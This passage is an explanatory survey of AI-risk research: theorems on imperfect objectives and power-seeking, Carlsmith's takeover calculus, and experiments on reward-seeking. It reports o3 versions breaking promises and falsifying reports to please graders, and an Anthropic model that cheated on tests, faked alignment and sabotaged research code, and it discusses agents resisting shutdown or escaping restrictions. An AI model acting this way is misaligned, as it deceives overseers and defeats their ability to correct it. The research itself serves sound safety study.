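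The rest of the disagreement is about how much valuable work is hard in the relevant sense, and how much speed an owner gives up by keeping people in charge of the plan. Drexler could agree with Barnett and Gillen on every definition and still disagree with them on either question. Records of which systems companies buy, and how much they let those systems decide, bear on both. Drexler's forecast gains support if owners of general agents routinely make the strategic choices themselves and lose little by it, and loses support if owners stop reading the plans because reading takes too long.

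Experiments are needed to determine whether training creates aims that extend beyond the training task. They are also needed to tell whether a system that failed at a long task was competently pursuing the wrong result or had stopped pursuing any consistent result, since only the first fits the premise that the system is optimising. Mathematics can help with the narrower question of what would follow if a system did optimise an imperfect objective.

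## Theorems on imperfect objectives and the pursuit of power

Researchers have proved theorems about what might follow if a system optimises an objective that leaves out some of what people want. Some theorems concern how much a designer would have to tell the system to make its objective safe, which bears on the mismatch premise. Others concern whether most objectives give a system reason to keep running and gain power, as the instrumental convergence thesis holds. The disputes are about the proofs' assumptions and how widely their conclusions apply.

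### How much a safe objective has to convey

In the model of Marklund and colleagues, a designer's true preferences are a reward function, r*, with values between −1 and 1. This function is too complex to write out, so the designer sends the agent a message about it, such as a list of rules or a large set of human choices between pairs of answers. The agent turns the message into a proxy reward function, r̂. It then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The message must be at least as long as the mutual information I(r*; r̂), the number of bits that r̂ carries about r*.

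Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two agents that know nothing about the designer's wishes. The first also knows nothing about its environment; their example is a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The best average true reward such an agent can get is the contemporary value, V₀, which is roughly what the designer had before using any AI. The second is extremely capable but optimises a reward function unrelated to anyone's wishes, so it might rearrange the world to suit a random pattern. Its true reward has average V̄ and standard deviation σ̄. In the scenarios they have in mind, V̄ and σ̄ are close to zero and V₀ is well above zero, so a score near zero is a disaster. They set a safety threshold, V†, somewhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, and count an average reward below it as catastrophic.

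The last ingredient is attainability, the highest probability with which any policy could bring about a given outcome. The designer doesn't know in advance which environment the agent will face, so the model averages this probability over the possible environments. Call the highest such average for any outcome p. Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are also independent of what is attainable. If the agent's average true reward is at least V†, then

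I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2)).

Bern(a) is a coin that lands heads with probability a. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For two coins it is

KL(Bern(a) ‖ Bern(b)) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

If the safety threshold is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, the first part of the sum is 0.5 × log₂(50), or about 2.82, and the second is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about −0.49. The divergence is therefore about 2.3 bits. If even the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about the designer's preferences.

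A simplified version of the proof explains the multiplication. Suppose outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will produce whichever outcome r̂ ranks highest in that group. To do well on average, r̂ must therefore tend to rank a good outcome first in every group. Raising the chance of a good top choice from 1 per cent to 50 per cent takes at least 2.3 bits per group, so the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits to cover all the groups, even though only one will be attainable.

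But 2.3 million bits is less than 300 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. The divergence also grows slowly, rising only from 2.3 bits to about 9 as V̄ + σ̄/2 falls from 0.01 to one in a million. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if attainability is extremely low. At an attainability of one in a trillion, 2.3 bits per situation come to about 290 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. At one in a billion billion, they come to about 290,000 terabytes, more than any designer could plausibly supply as feedback.

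Marklund and colleagues do expect astronomical figures. For their coding agent on the power grid, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations, not derived from measurements of any real system. For the divergence alone to reach a terabyte, with a threshold of 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Safe outcomes might be that rare among all conceivable streams of data, because nearly all streams are noise. But a designer could exclude most of the noise in a sentence if the agent can apply one instruction to many outcomes at once. The theorem therefore shows how safe objectives could be impossibly long, but not that they are.

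### Preferences that generalise

Theorem 1 does not allow an instruction to cover many outcomes, because it treats their rewards as independent. An agent that learns that a blackout at three o'clock is bad learns nothing about a blackout at one minute past three. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and in Theorem 2 they allow a limited kind of generalisation. They divide outcomes into known cells, with the same reward throughout each cell and independent rewards in different cells. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell. An agent attains a cell by bringing about any one of its outcomes, so cells may be much easier to attain than single outcomes, and the bound may be much lower.

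Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound could stay just as high. They consider a deterministic environment in which all the outcomes in a cell are equally attainable. A cell is then no easier to attain than one of its members, so grouping does not lower the bound. But this condition excludes the most ordinary reason for grouping outcomes. Suppose each outcome includes a record of 100 coin tosses that nobody cares about, and the environment fixes how the coins land. Any particular record then has an attainability of at most one in 2¹⁰⁰, and Theorem 1 requires more than 10³⁰ bits. If the designer groups together all the outcomes that differ only in the tosses, that requirement disappears. Outcomes in such a group are not equally attainable, since only one sequence of tosses can happen. The bound therefore stays large only if the designer is very uncertain about which of the outcomes people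 care about will be within the agent's reach.

A single reliable option also weakens the bound, because p is taken from the most attainable cell. Suppose that "the grid runs as it did before" is a cell, and that the agent could bring it about in half the environments the designer considers possible. With a divergence of 2.3 bits, the requirement is then under five bits. The theorem gives only a minimum, so a safe objective may still be hard to write. It also assumes that the agent already has the designer's concept of the grid running as before. That concept might take a lot of information to convey, or a model might learn it from the huge amount of text in which people describe what they want. That text is in effect a much longer message than any rulebook, but a model can learn what people want without adopting it as its objective.

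The catastrophe threshold V† can be as high as V₀, so an agent that does slightly worse on average than having no AI can count as catastrophic. The theorem supports a claim about catastrophe in the ordinary sense only if V† is much lower on the designer's scale, and lowering it also reduces the requirement.

### The gains from limited optimisation

Theorems 1 and 2 describe an agent that finds the policy that scores best on the proxy. In Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, the agent optimises only partially. It starts with a probability distribution over uninformed policies and shifts probability towards those with high proxy reward, but incurs a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution. The optimisation pressure, λ, sets the weight of proxy reward relative to the penalty. Each policy's final probability is proportional to its starting probability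 multiplied by e^(λ × expected proxy reward).

Suppose an agent can follow 1,000 policies, all equally likely at first. Of these, 499 have a true reward of 0.6 and 500 have a true reward of 0.4, and the proxy reward matches the true reward for each of them. The last policy is a trick with a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 1. With no optimisation (λ = 0), the average true reward is about 0.50. At λ = 5 it rises to 0.53, because the agent favours the better ordinary policies and still rarely uses the trick. At λ = 20 the agent uses the trick most of the time, and the average falls to −0.77.

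Theorem 3 shows that gains like the one at λ = 5 are possible however little the designer communicates. For any positive number of bits, some proxy conveys no more than that and lets the agent do better than V₀ at some positive λ, provided the starting policies sometimes differ in true reward. The proof uses a proxy made of a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. A small amount of optimisation pressure then moves the agent, on average, towards policies with higher true reward.

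The theorem does not establish how large the gain is, how much optimisation is safe, or that every proxy works. Developers already limit optimisation in practice, by stopping training early or by penalising a language model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. These systems may be in the range where optimisation yields gains, or they may be past the peak, and no theorem shows which. The deployment premise makes this more worrying, because a firm that sees its system improve with more optimisation has a reason to keep going, and the average reward could keep rising until shortly before the trick dominates.

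Marklund and colleagues also suggest that the agent should keep learning what people want. The designer could give feedback while watching it work, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and infer people's preferences from its surroundings. This would remove much of the burden that Theorem 1 describes. The contingency plan is long because the designer must write it before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable, whereas a designer who can answer questions later needs to judge only the options that come up.

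This works only if the agent asks before it does something irreversible, and if people can judge what it shows them. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) add in *Extinction Risks from AI* that the feedback process can become a target. An agent continually trained on people's approval is in effect maximising long-run approval, so it could gain by influencing those people. If the agent keeps learning preferences, people therefore no longer have to write a complete objective, but they do have to protect the feedback that corrects the agent. That may well be easier, but Marklund and colleagues leave the conditions for success to future work.

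### Why most reward functions favour staying on

A mismatched objective does not by itself lead to a struggle over power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known theorem on the link between objectives and power. It applies to Markov decision processes. In these, an agent moves among a finite set of states, each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities, and a reward function gives each state a number.

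In a simple example, an agent can settle permanently in any of four states. In one it is shut down, and the other three require it to stay on. The agent maximises its long-run average reward, so it goes to the state with the highest reward. If each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, the agent stays on under three quarters of reward functions.

Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all the ways of rearranging its numbers among the states, so they do not need to assume that the states are equally likely to be best. Rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of these, and another state gets it in the other 18. The general theorem covers more complicated environments, including ones with chance events, but its guarantee is weaker. If one set of long-run possibilities contains a copy of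 another, then at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even if they are unrelated to the game's score.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure of the power of a state s is

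(1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is an average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only receive that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two random rewards.

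This notion of power is modest, since an agent can gain it by keeping its options open, without taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with long horizons would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they note that they lack a formal understanding of when such agents would disempower others. Some states with more power are also not on the best route, because reaching them can be a detour for most reward functions. Finally, the theorem counts all rearrangements equally, while designers try to choose good reward functions. A designer who wants the agent to accept shutdown is deliberately looking for one of the six arrangements.

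### From perfect agents to trained ones

Real systems are not perfect optimisers, and they may not pursue the reward that trained them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) addresses the first problem by replacing the assumption of perfect optimisation with retargetability, which means roughly that changing a procedure's target can redirect its choices from one set of options to another. Where many more targets lead to staying on than to shutting down, a retargetable procedure will stay on for most targets, even if it chooses imperfectly. The paper finds that a range of decision procedures are retargetable.

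Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the second problem. They assume that training gives an agent some goal, which need not be the training reward, and consider every goal under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the coin-collecting game described earlier, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both such goals. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

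The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose shutdown is the best choice under one of these goals, and that by staying on the agent could reach n states that it can keep returning to. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states creates a new goal, under which the agent avoids shutdown because it can collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying on. The new goal still fits the training record, because none of these states appeared in training. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has at least n counterparts that favour staying on, so the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. With three such states, the figure is again three quarters.

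Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions behind the result. The agent must learn a goal at all, it must care enough about later rewards, and it must be unable to reach any state from training from the new situation. Most importantly, training must pick a goal at random from all those that fit, so in effect it teaches the agent nothing about how to value states it has not visited. Marklund and colleagues' first theorem likewise assumes that information about one outcome does not carry over to another. Both results are therefore much less relevant if training on some cases shapes a system's preferences in new ones, and more relevant if systems generalise unpredictably.

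*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with broad misaligned goals would behave well while it expected penalties for misbehaviour. Training would reward the good behaviour and so strengthen the goals behind it, and the system would seek power more directly once it detected that training was over. This explains how misaligned goals might survive training, but it assumes that the system already has them. Carlsmith, though sympathetic to the power-seeking argument, raises the possibility that developers who actively try to train systems not to seek power may not find it very hard. Human beings evolved to be fond of power, but no one was trying to prevent that.

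### From useful power to catastrophic power

The leading critique of this work is by the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on AI risk often run together:

- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

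Only the last claim supports the power premise, and it does not follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Many people pursue some power, but very few pursue world domination. An AI system might have slightly wrong goals, such as valuing humans drinking green tea a little too much, and still be unwilling to disempower anyone. For the argument to hold, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this concern.

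Thorstad doubts that training will produce such extreme errors. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would consider doing this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally, but weaker evidence about what a system will do after heavy training on a flawed score, because a system can describe the right action and still choose another.

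Thorstad's first objection to the theorem is that a system might resist shutdown without wanting to disempower humanity, even though any system that already wanted to do so would resist shutdown. Even a strong preference for keeping options open might not lead a system to disempower humanity. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

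Thorstad's next objection uses an example he calls Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move around in but never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem now favours entering it, so designers could apparently make AI safe by giving it somewhere harmless to go. A defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that if we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states in Dreamland, we can also infer little from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

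His last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we listed many more crimes he could commit against her, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. Neither his upbringing nor a reasonable training process assigns values at random. This is his most damaging objection because it also applies to Krakovna and Kramar's extension, which restricts the rearrangements to goals that fit the training record but treats everything outside that record as random.

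### A more general argument for instrumental convergence

Tarsney (2025) wrote *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* partly in reply to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique. He agrees that the existing theorems rely on narrow assumptions and builds a more general case that does not depend on counting states. In his framework, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events. Each plan it could follow gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to every final outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

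In the simplest version of this definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. A stricter version requires the more powerful position to extend the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. In that case the agent chooses it with probability 1, and will take a small risk to get it.

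This gives a better reason to expect self-preservation. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent can usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Dreamland has less force here, because an agent that stays out can often still go in later. If the agent must enter now or never, neither choice's range of lotteries need contain the other's, so Tarsney's simplest result yields no prediction.

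That limitation is widespread, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney tries a looser definition, under which one position is more powerful than another if it would contain all the other's lotteries after some relabelling of outcomes. He can then prove only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, and in some cases the two choices are equally likely. He also proves that no definition of power that serves as a convergent goal can rank every pair of options. The exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Absolute power includes every possible lottery, so it is at least as good as any other position whatever the agent wants.

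Tarsney's results support the claim that agents will pursue power, at least if they maximise expected utility. They give less support to the claim about catastrophic power. The agents he models are as likely to value human disempowerment as to dislike it, because he draws their goals at random, without regard to what anyone trained them to want. He says he is defending one premise and is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because it is unclear whether developers will find it hard to train out unwanted tendencies.

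### When seeking power would be worth it

In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith concedes that he had earlier left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. An agent with some reason to seek power won't necessarily seek it, since it weighs that reason against everything else it cares about. The essay predates Thorstad's 2026 paper but answers much the same complaint by setting out what would have to be true for an AI system to seek power in a dangerous way.

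Some of the conditions concern the system's agency. The system must not only plan, as Carlsmith required in his earlier report, but also stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and consider plans that involve seizing power. Other conditions concern its motives, since it must care at least a little about results in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. For example, a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to profit from stolen computers. Carlsmith expects capable AI agents to meet most of these conditions by default, because companies want systems that can run a business or carry out a scientific project. He is less sure that they will have long horizons, since many useful tasks are short.

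The remaining conditions concern incentives, and here he thinks the case is much less clear. Power-seeking must look better to the system than its best alternative. A simple version of his framework is

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S,

where p is the system's estimate of its chance of success, A is how much it values the power it would gain, I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, F is how much it dislikes a failed attempt, and S is how satisfied it would be without trying.

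Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system, steal $10 million and go on the run. On an invented scale, let A be 40, I (her dislike of lying and stealing) be 15, F be 60 and S be 10. With an even chance of success, the left side is −17.5, and she stays honest. With a 99 per cent chance, it is about 24, and she steals. If I is 35 instead, the left side is only about 4 even with a 99 per cent chance, and she stays honest.

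Carlsmith says the traditional argument assumes a superintelligent system that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a system would be unlikely to fail, and it could probably find a way that its values don't rule out, much as Barnett and Gillen's system looks for loopholes in its constraints. Even a slight benefit from power could then be enough to motivate a takeover. If the system couldn't take over so easily, one would have to examine its options and motives in detail, which he thinks the classic literature neglects.

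This narrows the disagreement with Thorstad but does not remove it. The person in Thorstad's bank robbery example could also get away with it, but still refuses. Carlsmith's point about many routes works well against scruples about means, such as an aversion to lying or violence, but badly against a dislike of the result. If a system cares about people remaining in control, every route to takeover deprives them of that control, so A itself is low or negative. The claim about catastrophic power therefore also depends on how easy a takeover would be and whether training gives systems a strong enough preference for human control.

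Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent system would have an overwhelming advantage if progress were very fast, but he does not think this obvious. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to improve computer security and monitor the new one. But people would then depend on those systems too, and several systems might cooperate against humans or independently abandon their instructions. He therefore expects that, by default, humanity will rely on both restricting what AI systems can do and shaping what they want. Society treats crime the same way, by making it difficult and teaching children that it is wrong. Partial success at both may be enough, a possibility that theorems about random goals or perfect optimisation cannot capture.

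### Whether simple models can test the claim

Kovarik and colleagues doubt that a better theorem is within reach. They study the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They call this the extinction-level version of Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. Even if it is, it applies only to optimisation taken to the extreme, and does not predict how much optimisation would be dangerous or whether any real system will reach that point.

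They ask what a mathematical model must contain to test the usual argument for the hypothesis. By analogy, suppose someone argues that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A crude model can test this argument, but only if it includes the Moon's motion.

The argument that AI could cause human extinction has four steps, and each adds a requirement for the model. First, people cannot specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms, so the model cannot have built-in actions labelled "help" and "harm". Second, a wrong goal gives the system reason to take its surroundings apart for resources, so the model must allow almost everything in it to be dismantled. Third, humans depend on those surroundings, so the model must include something that represents their extinction. Fourth, a powerful system could get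 round any restrictions, so the model must allow at least one way of doing this, such as persuading people, making copies of itself, disabling the restrictions, or using effects that its designers did not foresee. For example, a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle might persuade a person to act for it, or upload its code to a nearby computer.

The theorems in this field do not meet these conditions. Turner and colleagues' smallest environment has no people and only a handful of states, one of which is shutdown. Marklund and colleagues score each outcome by how good it is, so their model represents the difficulty of defining human concepts only as an amount of missing information. Neither model represents a system that dismantles the world or escapes from restrictions. Each condition makes a model harder to solve, and nobody can calculate the best strategy in the real world, which meets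 them all. Experiments could replace proof, but the most informative ones might require building the powerful systems in question. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods could be unable to detect the danger, if it exists.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic about the argument as a whole. Their conditions apply to a model used to test every step together, and they allow that researchers could split the problem into parts and study each with a simpler model. The existing theorems are useful in this way because they show which assumptions their results depend on. The most important assumption is that researchers can infer little about a system's preferences in some cases from its training on others, and this can be tested on systems far too weak to be dangerous.

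## Experiments on what broad training teaches models to pursue

In experiments, what a language model learns in one setting often changes its behaviour in settings its trainers never used. This contradicts the most extreme form of the theorems' assumption, so whether the mismatch premise holds depends on what carries over. A model trained on thousands of different tasks might learn to pursue what its developers intended, or it might learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards.

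Early experiments used small game-playing programs. In the 2022 study that included the coin-collecting example, researchers also trained a program to open chests with keys in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, the program kept gathering more than it could use. Such programs do not represent a grader, whereas large language models learn from text that describes how developers train and score them.

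### Why varied training could favour one general habit

Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on 100,000 attempts spread evenly over ten kinds of task. Each kind has its own useful habits, such as checking the units in a physics problem, and each of these habits gets practice in 10,000 attempts. A habit of working out how the grader will score the answer can help with all ten kinds, so it gets practice in all 100,000. If the developers spread the same 100,000 attempts over 1,000 kinds of task, each task-specific habit gets practice in only 100 attempts, but the general one still gets practice in all 100,000.

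*Physics of RL*, a post from early 2026, turns this reasoning into a toy model. It sorts attempts into those in which the model reasons about how to get reward and those in which it does not. The core resembles the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form the equation is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀),

where p is the share of attempts with reward-seeking reasoning, s₁ is the average score of those attempts, and s₀ is the average score of the rest. The post calls the difference between the two scores the skill gap. As long as the gap is positive, reward-seeking spreads. With a constant gap of 0.1, it takes about 46 units of time to grow from 1 per cent of attempts to half of them. Starting from one attempt in 10,000, it takes about 92 units, which is only twice as long.

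But the gap can change. The model also improves at tasks without thinking about reward, and it improves faster at whichever approach it uses more. If the ordinary approach catches up within 30 units, reward-seeking stops spreading before it accounts for most attempts. Reward-seeking may also start with no advantage and come to account for most attempts because the model gets better at it more quickly.

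The variety of environments matters because the post assumes that a model which learns to reason about reward in one environment will also do so more in similar ones, and that these effects add up. If ten environments all strengthen the habit and it transfers fully between them, it spreads ten times as fast and grows from 1 per cent to half of attempts in about 5 units. Habits that work in only one environment do not get this speed-up. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more environments it needs before it dominates. Each tenfold drop in its starting share can be offset by multiplying the number of environments by a roughly fixed factor.

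The pattern held in simulations where environments differed in difficulty, learning speed and similarity, but only if reward-seeking raised scores on average and transferred at least as well as skills that ignore reward. The post also describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. For example, it assumes that ordinary practice at a task never improves the reward-seeking way of doing it, although a model that understands a task better should also be better at pleasing its grader. Dropping that assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach. A reader raised a difficulty that would make it harder to reach. If reasoning about the grader takes effort and only helps a model that already has ordinary skill at the task, the model may gain more by putting that effort into the skill.

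A more basic limit is that the mechanism favours general habits of every kind, many of them harmless, such as doing arithmetic and working out what the user wants. When the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, a model that aims to help the user scores as well as one that aims to please the grader, so their scores don't favour either. Aiming to please the grader has an advantage only when the grader rewards something the user doesn't want, for example when software tests accept code that doesn't work. How much reward-seeking to expect therefore depends on how often graders make mistakes that a model can predict.

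*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) moves from toy models to real training. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related behaviour, wrote it with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on a range of models and training set-ups. It makes the same prediction as the toy model: with total computing power held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Developers also use varied training to make systems general, so if the prediction holds, the work that would make the capability premise true also makes this kind of mismatch more likely.

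### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes several cases of models reasoning openly about their graders. In one test, the user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training for a random odd number. A stray block of text next to the request indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. The models sometimes acted for the grader without mentioning it, so their written reasoning is an incomplete guide to this behaviour.

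Højmark and colleagues instead measure whether a model would behave differently if it believed the grader wanted something else. Simply telling the model what the grader wants works badly, because capable models may recognise a test. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 conflicting preferences from a grader and a user, it treated the conflict as a trap and wrote its code in the user's preferred style. This could show loyalty to the user, or a good guess about what the testers would reward.

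The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They described a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. A language model expanded each authority's side of the story into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers then trained one copy of the model under study on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each authority wanted, not how AI models behaved, so that the copies could not simply imitate an example.

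The grader gap compares the two copies. Let f be a feature of the code, such as building a list in a single expression instead of with a loop. Let R be the share of programs that have the feature, G the grader, and D the opposing authority. Then

grader gap = R(G wants f, D wants the opposite) − R(G wants the opposite, D wants f).

If 90 per cent of the first copy's programs have the feature and 20 per cent of the second copy's do, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that follows D over the grader has a negative gap. A rate already near 0 or 100 per cent can move only slightly closer to that limit, so for their main comparison the researchers convert each R to log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting.

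The experiment includes an opposing authority because an earlier version without one failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favoured a certain coding style. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must support the law. Similarly, a model told only what the grader prefers may infer that users prefer the same thing, and follow the grader to help them. Putting the grader's preferences in conflict with the users' removes this explanation.

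The researchers applied the method to several versions of o3, saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They used three coding style questions that have no right answer, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap between the grader and other authorities tended to grow during training, more clearly in some sets of tasks than in others. The gaps among the other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authorities in general.

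Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task completed. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

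| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded completing the task, the odds that it would break its promise roughly doubled in the early version and rose by a factor of nearly 70 in the late version. In a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, this belief also made a small difference in the early version and a large one in the late version.

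Before it saw any of the documents, the late version already broke its promise at a rate close to 87 per cent, so learning that the leadership wanted honesty and the grader wanted the task done made little visible difference. When it learned instead that the grader wanted honesty and the leadership wanted the task done, it became mostly honest. In the early version, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general.

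To check that the measurement didn't always favour the grader, the researchers tried it on models whose aims they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for each. They also tried two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. The first, a version of gpt-oss-120b, had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The second, a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matches Redwood's view that it had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

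The 33-point gap for an unmodified, publicly released model may not mean that reward-seeking is already common, because the researchers could not rule out that something in their documents made the grader's wishes more persuasive than other people's. The growth of the gap during o3's training is better evidence than the size of any one gap, because a fixed bias in the documents would be present at every stage.

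Anthropic has found related signs in its own models' internal representations. Højmark and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited environments differently from those that were harder to exploit, and that the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The drop in reward suggests the model had been using that representation to earn reward.

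### No effect in Olmo 3

In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The attempt, a project for a course in AI safety research, did not find the effect. Olmo suits the experiment because its developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which rewards come from automatic checks such as software tests.

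Several differences between the models could explain this. OpenAI probably gave o3 far more reinforcement learning than Olmo, over a wider range of tasks. Both would matter in the toy model, where a rare habit takes time to spread and needs many environments to gain its advantage. Olmo's developers had also trained it on preferences between answers before the reinforcement learning began, while the o3 versions had no safety training. A model that already has a strong habit of serving users may be less likely to develop a habit of serving the grader.

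The implanted beliefs may also have had a weaker effect on Olmo. The method works only if the model already has concepts that match "the grader" and "the user", and Højmark and colleagues expect these concepts to sharpen as models become more capable. Even in their own experiments, models seldom mentioned the new beliefs on some tasks. A model that does not connect a belief with its task will show no gap, whatever it pursues.

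Olmo's reinforcement learning did affect how it reasons about tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* compares two versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version mentioned roughly twice as often that someone might be evaluating it. But a model can notice a test without caring about its result, so the increase is compatible with Olmo not seeking reward.

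The o3 trend may also come from some peculiarity of one training run, whose tasks and graders OpenAI has not published. Together, the two results support the claim that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but not that it reliably does. Repeating the measurement on open models with more reinforcement learning, with and without prior preference training, would show which of the differences matters.

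### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

A flawed score might also change a model's aims in ways other than making it seek reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic took a model that had learned only to predict text, taught it ways to cheat on programming tests, and then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic used in developing its real models. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, and tried to sabotage research code, including the code for the study itself.

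After ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training was effective, and so was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

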